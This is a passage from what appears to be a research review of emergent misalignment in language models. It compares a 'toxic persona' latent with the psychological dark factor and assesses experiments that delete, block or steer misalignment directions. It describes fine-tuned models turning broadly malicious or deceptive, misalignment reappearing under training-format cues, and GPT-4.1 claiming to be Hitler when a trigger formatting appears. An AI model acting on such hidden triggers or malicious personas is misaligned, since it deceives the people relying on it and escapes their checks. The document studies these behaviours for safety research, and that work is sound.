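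EMERGE's measure of deception also has problems, because a model that denies a fact when its instructions push it to may be obedient rather than malicious. The two judges agreed poorly with a human rater on deception, scoring 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These scores were lower than for any other behaviour except help with weapons. Deception and weapons were also the two behaviours that each formed a separate component. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but if the judges consistently misjudged what counts as a lie, deception could look more separate than it is. The shifts on weapons were so small that there was little variation to correlate with anything, a problem psychologists also have with questionnaires on sadism.

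Deception's relationship to the other behaviours also varied with the training data. After training on wrong science, the models that became worst overall also tended to become the most deceptive, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was −0.19 after training on insecure code and 0.12 after training on bad medical advice. Each figure is uncertain because there were only eight models per dataset, but together they are hard to reconcile with either a single disposition that always includes lying or a lying circuit that is always separate.

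Running EMERGE's 400 deception prompts on Llama with Berg and Lulla's three features turned up would address the disagreement directly. If the model denied known facts more often than usual, the two scenarios missed a real effect. If it didn't, there would be stronger evidence that the features affect exploitation without increasing deception, since the result would rest on 400 prompts instead of two.

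## Are the dark factor and the toxic persona the same kind of thing?

The closest counterpart of the dark factor (D) in language models is the large component that Domingues and colleagues found across 104 fine-tuned models, not the toxic persona latent. Like the psychologists, they looked for what rises and falls together across many individuals, whereas Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona by changing one model and observing the result.

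| | Dark factor (D) | Main component across fine-tuned models | Toxic persona latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | People | Models after different training | Activations inside one model |
| How researchers found it | Correlations between questionnaire answers | Correlations between rates of bad behaviour | Ranking latents by how much fine-tuning raised them, then steering with them |
| What it contains | Selfish harm, malicious harm and beliefs that excuse both | Everything from abuse to made-up facts | Toxic speech and violence, mostly from unsavoury characters |
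| Evidence that it causes bad behaviour | Predicts later traits, but no experiment has changed it separately | Weak, since it may only measure how well the training worked | Adding it makes GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduces misalignment |

### Comparing people and changing a model

D describes differences between people, so there would be no D to find if everyone were equally malicious. The toxic persona latent, by contrast, would exist in GPT-4o even if there were no other models.

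Correlations across people don't show what would happen if one person changed. The fastest typists tend to make the fewest errors, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a typist who tries to go faster makes more errors. Similarly, sadistic people may tend to be spiteful even if making one person more sadistic would not make that person more spiteful. Steering a model tests this kind of change directly.

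D is also more stable than latent #10. People's D scores hardly change over five weeks, whereas the latent's activity can rise when GPT-4o processes a pilot's boast about firing on a crowd and fall when the text moves on to the weather. In this respect the latent is more like a mood or a role than a personality trait, although fine-tuning can permanently raise its average activity.

D and the toxic persona overlap only partly. D includes the executive who keeps selling a faulty heater to protect his bonus, thinks customers should look after themselves, and probably considers himself a decent man. GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona latent was more like a cartoon villain who wants power over everyone and doesn't need an excuse. To match D, the latent would also have to make the model more willing to excuse harm, for example by arguing that gullible people deserve to lose their money.

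D is a pattern across a population and the latent is part of a mechanism, so they are different kinds of thing. They could still be related if the mechanism reproduces the pattern.

### Inheriting the pattern from people

The toxic persona may reflect the dark factor because language models learn by predicting human writing, which describes many cruel, greedy and vengeful people. If cruel people also tend to be vengeful, a model that has learned this will better predict what a cruel person does next. When fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character, as in the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, that character should then have the traits that tend to occur together in malicious people.

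Models learn how human traits go together. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave several models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 questions about the Big Five personality traits, and asked them to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. The correlations between scales in the predicted answers closely followed those in the real answers, and a method based only on similarity of wording did worse. However, none of the nine questionnaires measured a dark trait.

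Every language model that Liu and colleagues tested also predicted stronger correlations than those found in people. Google's Gemini 2.5 predicted correlations 1.42 times as strong, so a human correlation of 0.30 between two scales became about 0.43. Liu and colleagues think this is because the models leave out the noise in human answers, such as misread questions and careless ticks, which weakens correlations. Noise could plausibly have an effect of this size. If both scales have a reliability of 0.70, a true correlation of 0.43 would be measured as 0.43 × 0.70, or about 0.30.

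Models may also exaggerate correlations less when they have more information about a person. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models received a much richer description of each person, including a whole set of psychological measures. The pattern of correlations between the Big Five and other scales matched the human pattern at 0.96 to 0.98. That figure ignores uniform exaggeration, and Gemini 2.5 would have scored about 0.96 on it too. But the models' correlations differed from the human ones by only about 0.05 on average, whereas exaggerating a correlation of 0.30 to 0.43 is an error of 0.13. A model given only 20 answers may fill in the missing information from its idea of a typical person.

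### Inheriting a stereotype of villains

Much of the writing about malicious people is fiction, and fictional villains may be more consistently bad than real ones. A film villain who cheats at cards is usually cruel to his servants too, while a real man who cheats on his expenses may be kind to everyone he meets. If models learn about malice mostly from fictional villains, dark traits will be more strongly correlated in models than in people, and experiments on models will overstate how much spite and sadism have in common in people.

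An early test of D on ChatGPT fits this idea. In *Behind the Screen*, Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly (2024) gave the 70-statement D questionnaire to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By default, GPT-4 scored between 1.45 and 2.00 out of 5 on every dark trait. When assigned an antagonistic personality, it scored between 4.17 and 4.58 on every one. Antagonism is low Agreeableness, which correlates with D at about 0.64 in people, so many disagreeable people are not especially dark. But GPT-4 responded to "antagonistic" as if it meant greedy, spiteful and sadistic all at once.

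Berg and Lulla got a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B. In one comparison condition, they told the model to be a Machiavellian person, and its score for enjoying other people's suffering rose from 1.25 to 4.42 out of 5. Its callousness score reached the maximum. Among people in the Spanish study of the dark tetrad, Machiavellianism correlated at only 0.42 with sadism, so a typical manipulator is not very sadistic.

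Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, wrote 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, based partly on the Short Dark Triad. The correlations between the three dark triad traits were 0.90 to 0.97 in models, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 in people.

Noise can't explain a gap that large. For noise to reduce a correlation of 0.90 to 0.25, the human scales would need an average reliability of about 0.28, and dark triad scales usually have a reliability of around 0.7. But the human correlations depend on the questionnaire. Among 13,467 North Americans who filled in the Short Dark Triad, they were 0.72 to 0.92 after a statistical model removed the noise. Compared with those figures, language models mainly exaggerate the links with narcissism.

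Lee and colleagues also suspect that their prompts inflated the figures for models, because they told the models to have high or low levels of a trait. They are very likely right. Suppose that half of a group plays a character like GPT-4's default, with every dark trait below 2, and the other half plays its antagonist, with every trait above 4. All the traits will then correlate at nearly 1 across the whole group, whatever their relationship within each half.

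Fine-tuning gives a result that is harder to attribute to role-play instructions in the test. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on narcissistic answers, the average psychopathy score rose even more than the narcissism score, although psychopathy started lower and had more room to rise. In people, however, someone who loves being admired need not be callous. Among the 318 adults in the same study, narcissism was the trait least closely related to the other two.

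Dark traits are not completely bundled together in models. After training on narcissistic answers, the models' scores for reading other people's emotions rose from 3.62 to 4.16, but they barely changed (3.63) after training on Machiavellian answers. People high in narcissism also rated themselves as better at reading emotions, so models and people share this difference between dark traits. However, we would expect the same result from a stereotype, since a vain character would probably claim to be good at most things.

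A more decisive test would have readers rate several hundred fictional villains and real offenders on the same set of dark traits. If the correlations between traits in models were closer to those among the villains than to those among the offenders, that would be good evidence that models learned the stereotype.

### Why a model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence

Most of these comparisons rely on models' answers about themselves. When Weber and colleagues ran the D questionnaire 100 times on each model, GPT-3.5 averaged about 1.6 by default, lower than roughly 94% of the people who had taken the test on its website, and GPT-4 averaged about 1.9, lower than roughly 88%. A single instruction raised GPT-4's score to 4.38. An actor could also answer as Iago, but he has a personality of his own to go back to, whereas a chat model's default answers come from the Assistant, which is also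 a character.

Weber and colleagues also calculated correlations between tests, treating the 100 runs as if they were 100 people. In GPT-4, agreeableness and D correlated at −0.66 when the D questionnaire came first and at −0.82 when it came second. The model could see its earlier answers and may have kept its later ones consistent with them. The runs also all came from one model, so these correlations describe its random variation between conversations and are not comparable with correlations between people.

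Comparing different models has its own problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested whether models respond to the content of a question or just favour one end of the scale. Questionnaires contain reversed statements, such as "I keep my cool" in a test of anxiety. On a scale from 1 to 5,

answer to a normal statement = trait + bias

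answer to a reversed statement = 6 − trait + bias

An anxious person with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 to normal statements and 2 to reversed ones. A model with an average trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both. The two kinds of answer correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in bias. For anxiety and similar feelings, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 models. The share of variation that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, or 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, it was 81% to 90% for the models. Larger models and commercial ones were less biased but still had some bias.

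The D questionnaire is fairly well protected against indiscriminate agreement because about half its statements are reversed. A model that gave the same answer to everything would score about 3, so GPT-4's scores of 1.9 and 4.4 must reflect what the statements meant. The Short Dark Triad is much more vulnerable because only five of its 27 statements are reversed. If a model started agreeing one point more with every statement, its average would rise by (22 − 5) / 27 = 0.63 even if it had become no darker. This probably didn't happen to the models that Lulla and colleagues trained, because they had balanced the training answers between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

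Reversed statements don't remove every confusion. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variation in their scores. Models high on this component were more willing to claim feelings and bodily sensations and less inclined to agree with socially desirable statements. It was not a dark factor, but it could affect sadism scores, because a statement like "Hurting people would be exciting" describes a feeling and is also highly undesirable. Models could differ in their sadism scores because some avoid claiming any excitement. Human ratings of the statements explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the statements related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unclear.

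Answers also depend on what seems to be at stake. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models Lee and colleagues' dark triad questions. The baseline prompt promised that the answers were private, while others described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre or an evaluation for a court. Most models scored lower on the dark traits when a good impression would help and higher when a bad one would. The effects were generally larger for the job, and larger still when the researchers openly asked for a bad impression. Machiavellianism and narcissism shifted most, while psychopathy shifted less and varied more between models.

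People fake their answers too, so the D researchers also used a coin toss that nobody could check. A promise of privacy to a model is only text in the prompt.

A low score may hide malice inside the model. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) looked for a related kind of hidden malice, in how models judge someone else's motives. In its scenario, a doctor reports a colleague who billed an insurer for treatment that never happened. The models rated the doctor as less interested in harming the colleague and more concerned for other people than human readers did. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, Wu and Shi also trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the activations how strongly the model represents a motive. They put the probe readings and the model's ratings on a scale where 0 is a text that states the opposite motive and 1 is a text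 that states the motive outright.

When the doctor reported the colleague internally, the probe reading for intent to harm was 0.10 and the model's rating was −0.02, a difference small enough to be chance. So the model did not represent the doctor as more malicious than it rated him. For his sense of duty, the probe reading was 0.69 but the rating was 1.18, so the model rated him higher than its activations supported.

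If models overstate their own virtue in the same way, their D scores will be too low, because many of the reversed statements in the D questionnaire describe decent behaviour. But the experiment tested only how one small model judged a fictional doctor, which is very different from measuring the model's own dispositions. Steering produced a result closer to D theory, which combines self-interest and intent to harm. Pushing Gemma's activations towards one malevolent motive raised its ratings of both to human levels, so Gemma may represent them partly together, at least when it judges other people.

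### A test of equivalence

To test whether the toxic persona is a version of D, researchers could fine-tune several hundred copies of GPT-4o on varied data and measure their choices rather than their self-descriptions. The tests would cover spite, sadism, selfish harm and excuses for harm, and a large group of people would take the same tests. If the two are equivalent, a general factor should appear in both groups with similar loadings, and latent #10 should be most active in the copies with the highest factor scores.

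If the toxic persona latent represents the same thing as the dark factor (D), steering it should change each behaviour in proportion to that behaviour's loading on D. Suppose that sadism loads 0.8, spite 0.6 and the wish for admiration 0.3 (invented figures). Steering that raises D by one standard deviation should then raise the three by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 standard deviations. If the latent instead represents a stock villain, all three might rise by about the same amount. If the model becomes crueller without making more excuses for harm, the latent lacks part of what defines D.

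Similar directions inside the model would not be enough to show that malevolent traits share one factor. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the directions for some of the Big Five traits overlapped, although psychologists treat these traits as separate dimensions of personality. Overlap between a spite direction and a sadism direction may therefore be ordinary.

Even if the toxic persona matched the dark factor perfectly, we still wouldn't know what produces the pattern in people. If human dark traits form a network in which they reinforce one another, a model could still learn their correlation as a fact about one type of character. Deleting that character might then remove both spite and sadism from the model, although treating one of them in a person would only weaken the other.

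## Can the shared part be taken out of a model?

If malevolence in a model is one factor, deleting it should stop every kind of malicious behaviour. The model's other abilities should survive, and the malice should not return with a different prompt or a little more training. No experiment has met all these conditions, and none has measured spite or sadism. The experiments so far test whether misalignment in general has a shared part that researchers can remove.

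Nadaf, an independent researcher, ran the most thorough of them in 2026 on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba.

### A subspace from the untouched model

Misalignment directions usually come from models that are already misaligned, so they could be side effects of the fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for a representation of bad characters in the original model instead, in four steps:

1. The model answered a question under a neutral instruction that did not describe the speaker.
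2. The model processed the same answer twice more. One instruction described the speaker as someone who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and the other as someone who gives careful and helpful guidance.
3. Nadaf averaged the activations over the words of the answer at each of 24 middle layers, then subtracted the careful version from the reckless one. The words were identical, so the difference came from the instructions.
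4. Twelve questions on one subject gave 12 × 24 = 288 of these differences, and Nadaf kept the four directions that captured the most of them.

The four directions define a subspace, just as two directions on a floor define the whole floor. Deleting a subspace means setting the amount of each of its directions to zero.

Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and compared the resulting subspaces by the average squared cosine of the angles between them. This score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. The six pairs of subjects scored between 0.48 and 0.55, which corresponds to angles of roughly 45 degrees and means that any two subjects share about half of their subspaces. Random subspaces would score about 4 / 5,120, or 0.0008.

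Nadaf also combined the four subspaces into a core of eight directions, which contains 89% to 94% of each. This is weaker evidence of sharing than it seems, because eight directions chosen to fit 16 would contain half of them on average, even if the four subjects had nothing in common.

Nadaf's instructions contrast reckless speakers with careful ones, but they don't separate recklessness from malice. A man who tells his neighbour to stop taking her blood pressure tablets is reckless if he can't be bothered to look them up, and malicious if he hopes she will collapse. The subspace could therefore represent indifference to harm and not spite or sadism.

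Nadaf then examined three models that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Training had shifted their activations in similar ways (the overlap index of 0.90 mentioned earlier). Training on one subject also affected the models' preference for misaligned answers on another. Nadaf measured this preference as how much more likely a model was to give a prepared misaligned answer than a prepared aligned one, on a logarithmic scale. Bad financial advice raised it by 51 on medical questions, while bad medical advice raised it by only 11 on financial questions. Nadaf left out the sports model because there were too few suitable sports questions.

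Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less sharing in Qwen2.5-32B. They calculated a misalignment direction for insecure code and for each of the three kinds of bad advice. They then "whitened" the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, because two directions can otherwise look similar just because both lie where all activations vary most. Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine between different datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, whereas directions from separate training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

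Nadaf instead guarded against the same problem by comparing the trained models with random adapters. The studies also used different model sizes and training methods, so it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate. Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a partly shared subspace rather than a single axis, which is compatible with the half-overlap Nadaf found in the original model.

Even a shared subspace can contain several characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched four open models for features that grew stronger during misalignment training, and found ones related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features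 and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that models learn malice partly from fiction.

### Deleting it during fine-tuning

Nadaf fixed the subspace before any fine-tuning, then tried several ways of using it. The table gives the share of misaligned answers and a comparison for each method.

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% with no deletion, 27.5% after deleting a random subspace |
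| Stop fine-tuning from changing weights along the subspace | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without this restriction |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activations as it answers | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment after adding a random vector |
| Delete the subspace from the fine-tuned model's activations as it answers | Misalignment falls by 36% | Misalignment rises by about 2% after deleting a random subspace |

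The drop from 27.7% to 0.0% is the best evidence yet that misalignment has a removable core. It held across three training runs, and none of the answers to the 83 groups of test questions was misaligned. The model also became slightly more coherent, so it had not broken down. Nadaf's subspace overlapped with a direction that represents the helpful assistant, so the deletion might have worked by disrupting that direction. Removing the overlapping part from the subspace did not change the result.

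The random subspace is a weak control even though it had the same number of directions. Four random directions out of 5,120 normally account for very little of a model's activations, so deleting them hardly disturbs anything. A fairer comparison would delete four other directions that the model uses as heavily as the shared ones. Nadaf acknowledges that this control is missing.

Restricting the weights had no effect, although it targeted the same subspace. Fine-tuning can evidently strengthen a direction in the activations by changing weights that point elsewhere, because later layers convert the effects of those changes into that direction.

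The deletion also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The unedited model gave bad advice on about 90% of prompts in the subject it was fine-tuned on, and the edited model never did. Both results came from the same alignment scores, so anything that makes a model more aligned everywhere will also make it appear to have lost the narrow behaviour. But the edited model may have been unable to learn from the bad advice at all, because it could no longer represent the kind of person who gives it.

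### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Other experiments have stopped broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and looked for latents that could make the original model misaligned and also make the misaligned model better. They chose 20 of these and repeated the training with a penalty:

penalty = λ × sum of (rise in each latent above its level in the original model)²

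The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a latent has a value of 0.5 in the original model and 0.9 in the new one, it adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the sum. If its value falls to 0.2, it adds nothing. For latents that misalignment training weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to general test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were then incoherent. The 20 latents from the financial model also worked when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on other subjects, including health, law and insecure code. Averaged over six subjects, a penalty between these two strengths reduced misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by only about 4%. Blocking random latents did not have this effect. A common set of features is therefore responsible for much of the broad misalignment,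 and a model can lose most of that misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour it was trained on, such as giving bad financial advice.

But the misalignment gradually came back when training continued for more passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers to test whether they were rebuilding it, and it still came back. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the blocked layer with those of the original model, so it must have been passing through that layer along directions that the 20 latents didn't cover. A new search found more latents that could control the misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower but did not eliminate it.

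Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass when the whole subspace was missing. Twenty latents may have covered too little of one larger factor, or fine-tuning may produce malice from many unrelated directions. To tell these apart, researchers could keep adding newly found latents to the blocked set. If there is one factor, they should soon run out of latents that matter.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in July 2025, is closer to Nadaf's method. Researchers identify directions that represent an unwanted concept, delete them from the activations during fine-tuning, and test the model with the deletion switched off. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the technique reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a model from Mistral. Nadaf notes the practical drawback that researchers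 must first train a misaligned model to find the directions.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version, deleting only one misalignment direction while Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code. Among coherent answers in prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. Each condition had only one training run and the rates were low throughout, but the result agrees with the larger experiments.

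### Steering away can backfire

Another way of opposing the direction made misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and subtracted the misalignment direction from its activations during training. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 49.7% of the time, compared with 24.2% without the subtraction. The increase appeared in all three training runs, while subtracting a random direction gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

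The researchers think the training compensated for the steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts the bad advice best when its activations contain an amount of 3 along the direction. If the researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights have to supply 7, and the 7 remains once the steering stops. Deleting the direction avoids this because the amount is zero whatever the weights supply, so supplying more doesn't improve the predictions.

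The same reasoning suggests steering a model towards malice during training, which should leave its weights with less malice to learn. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared this with four other defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Adding an "evil" direction prevented emergent misalignment very well in ordinary fine-tuning, but it also weakened the narrow behaviour being trained and could prevent models from learning through reinforcement. The best method overall was to mix in safe examples that are much less probable under a misaligned model than under an aligned one.

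Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps when the training data is covertly harmful, like insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is obvious, like bad medical advice. Their experiments can't establish this, because they deleted the direction in one case and subtracted a fixed amount in the other, in models of different sizes. Deleting the direction also stopped Nadaf's model from becoming misaligned as it learned to give reckless advice, which is openly harmful. The method of removal therefore seems to matter more than the kind of data.

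### Deleting it afterwards

If a model is already malicious, the subspace can only be deleted after training. In Nadaf's study, this reduced misalignment by 36%. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%, but the reduction is clearly smaller than the one from deleting the subspace from the start. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or deletion may be less effective once training has finished.

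Drake and Eberstadt had somewhat more success with a 32B model trained on bad medical advice. Deleting the model's own direction from a band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction left it at about 22%. Deleting the model's own direction from every layer lowered misalignment to 3.1% but made the model less coherent. Deleting the insecure-code direction didn't help, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found in a medical model.

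*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried to restore a good trait instead. After training on risky financial advice, Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering it towards honesty reduced this to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The steered model scored 75% to 79% on a test of honesty, compared with 56% for the model before the financial training, so its misalignment was not simply a lack of honesty.

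Editing the weights would be a more permanent treatment than changing activations every time a model runs. Nadaf tried three edits:

- **Separating the disposition from the ability to portray it.** Nadaf tried to isolate the part of the subspace that makes the model misaligned by default from the part it needs to write as a bad character, and to delete only the first. The ability to portray bad characters fell at least as much as the misalignment did.
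- **Subtracting the subspace from what fine-tuning had changed.** Only 0.3% of the weight change lay in the subspace, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.
- **Clearing the subspace from the weights that write into it.** Nadaf then repeated the original extraction on the edited model, and about 97% of the structure it found lay inside the cleared subspace. The edit had left the model able to rebuild almost exactly what it was meant to remove.

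These failures are not independent, because all three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way. Nadaf found that fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a different set of weight directions, but did not try editing those after training. The edits also relied on the preference for prepared answers, not on answers the model wrote itself. These results show that one obvious way of editing weights fails, but leave open whether another could work.

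### Has the disposition gone, or is it hidden?

A model's misalignment rate can fall to zero because the shared part was removed or because it was only suppressed. To tell which, researchers have to try to bring the misaligned behaviour back.

One way to test whether the edit removed the disposition is to add the deleted direction back to the edited model and measure how much it takes to restore the misbehaviour. If the disposition were gone, a larger dose should be necessary. Nadaf's weight-edited model responded at the same dose as the unedited one, 0.15, and its response rose slightly more steeply. But adding a direction bypasses the weights that would normally produce it, so a model that could no longer produce malice by itself could still respond if its later layers had not changed. The 97% result matters more because there the model produced the structure itself.

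Another way is to change the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, almost none of the answers to the usual questions were misaligned.

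The same cue also worked, though barely, on models trained on harmless conversations after the insecure code. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the cue 0.41% of the time, so a user would rarely see what remained of the disposition.

Inoculation prompting hides the problem more thoroughly. Developers add an instruction to the bad training data that accounts for the behaviour, for example by asking for it, so that training changes the model's general character less. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment it reduced misalignment from 4.75% to zero, but the test questions didn't include cues from the training. Dubiński and colleagues did include such cues. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model then said it was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual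 formatting as the 90.

The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler unless the prompt contained an instruction of this kind. With the original instruction, they made the claim nearly 100% of the time, and some made it even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Inoculation had tied the character to a phrase, and the opposite instruction shared enough of its wording to trigger the character.

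A third test is to resume the bad training without the defence. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo's group on a penalty that keeps a model's answers close to the original model's. The penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little more training without it made the model broadly misaligned.

Any of these tests would suit an experiment on spite. A model might refuse to pay to harm a stranger in a neutral game but agree to pay when the prompt resembles its training data.

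### Losing the ability to play a villain

Nadaf's deletion succeeded, but it is unclear whether the model lost the tendency to act maliciously or the idea of a malicious person. These are clearly different in people, since a novelist can write a convincing torturer without wanting to hurt anyone. They may be less distinct in a language model, because the Assistant is itself a character that the model plays.

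In another experiment, Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the eight weight directions in which the three misaligned models had changed most. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when Nadaf blocked random directions instead. But the model's score for portraying a capable bad author on request also fell, from 9.3 to 3.5, while blocking random directions left it at 9.6. None of Nadaf's interventions substantially improved alignment while preserving the narrow behaviour.

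Taking away a model's ability to represent malice would damage the model rather than remove a disposition. The model would be a poor moderator, because it might not recognise a cruel joke, see why a message to a grieving widow was a threat, or spot a fraud that an ordinary model would catch.

Removing the disposition completely also conflicts with keeping the ability to portray it. If a model can still write a convincing sadist, a jailbreak prompt or a small amount of bad training can probably make the Assistant behave like one, which would mean the disposition has only been suppressed. A more realistic standard is that malice should be no easier to bring out of the treated model than out of one that never had the bad training.

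Researchers could apply this standard to Nadaf's model by asking it to play cruel characters in Costa and Vicente's role-play surveys and to identify cruel messages written by others. They could then test its ordinary behaviour with cues from the training data, and again after further training. If it could still portray and recognise cruelty but was no easier to corrupt than the original model, the deletion would have removed a disposition. If it could no longer do either, the 0.0% would mean only that the deletion had removed the model's knowledge of what a bad person is like.

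## Can spite or sadism be removed from a model on its own?

Removing all malevolence from a model may also remove its ability to write or recognise villains, so developers may prefer a smaller edit that removes only spite or only sadism. They might also want to treat the two traits differently. An AI system that negotiates with suppliers may need to retaliate when one of them breaks a contract, because a system that never retaliates is easy to exploit, but it doesn't need to enjoy making people suffer. Removing one trait while keeping some of the other is possible only if the model represents them separately.

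### What an "evil" vector contains

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions that each represent one character trait, such as sycophancy or evil. Researchers calculate them much like the hostility direction described earlier, using the answers a model gives when told to show the trait or its opposite.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines "evil" as seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to people out of malice. One of its prompts describes a man whose only goal is to make other people suffer and who finds satisfaction in the pain he causes. The definition mixes manipulation, malice and sadism, so deleting the resulting vector could make a model less evil without showing which of the three it had removed.

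The researchers also had a language model sort the evil answers into four types that come from the psychologist Roy Baumeister.

| Type of evil | Reason for the harm | Closest idea in D theory or in the definitions used here |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental evil | It is a means to something else | Selfish harm |
| Threatened egotism | Someone has challenged the attacker | Spite in response to mistreatment |
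| Idealism | The attacker thinks it is morally right | Beliefs that justify harm |
| Sadism | The attacker enjoys it | Sadism |

None of the types covers baseline spite, meaning harm to a stranger without pleasure, gain or grievance. Instrumental evil was the most common type, even though the prompt quoted above describes a sadist. In one illustration, the evil character takes the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet before returning it, which is selfish but not sadistic.

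The mixture of types of evil in the answers changed during training. Using copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved throughout pre-training, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working evil vector only 0.22% of the way through. Sadism then became more common in the evil answers early in pre-training. It also became more common in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. The rise in sadism suggests that the types of evil are partly separate, although the models may simply have become better at following a sadistic description.

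The mixture also depends on how researchers extract the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from descriptions of an evil character, dialogues and short stories. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, so deleting one would leave at least 87% of the length of either of the others. Each still made the model more evil on nearly all of the tests. In OLMo, the dialogue vector rarely produced sadism and produced more idealism than the others, while the description vector produced more threatened egotism. But in Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism, so there is no general rule about which method captures which type.

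GPT-4.1 labeled the answers in these comparisons. It agreed perfectly with human annotators about sadism, but the check included only six sadistic answers and two cases of threatened egotism. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors for evil as a whole. A vector for each type of evil would show more directly whether the model represents sadism separately from revenge.

### What an evil persona prefers

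A model that plays an evil character may use its ordinary machinery for preferences, applied to different things, rather than special machinery for malicious wishes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found some evidence of this in Google's Gemma-3-27B.

They repeatedly offered the model two tasks, recorded which one it completed, and calculated a score for how much it favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these scores using only the default Assistant's activations. Across 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, the probe's reading averaged 4.52 lower for the harmful task than for the harmless one under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under an evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a conversation is about, did not show this reversal.

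The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the Assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. That correlation explains only about 6% of the variance, so the two personas share at most some of their machinery. Steering gave stronger evidence of sharing. Gilg and colleagues could largely control which of two tasks each of six personas chose by adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other. On open-ended prompts, adding the direction made the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it didn't measurably change how evil the Assistant was.

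If a spite direction and a sadism direction turned out to be similar, the overlap might be a general signal for "I prefer this" that has nothing to do with malice. Deleting it could then disturb the model's harmless preferences too. Comparing spite with sadism therefore requires a harmless preference as a control, and instructions such as "you adore cheese", which Gilg and colleagues gave the model, could provide one. If the spite direction resembles the cheese direction as much as it resembles the sadism direction, spite and sadism share nothing beyond what preferences in general share.

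### Steering one trait at a time

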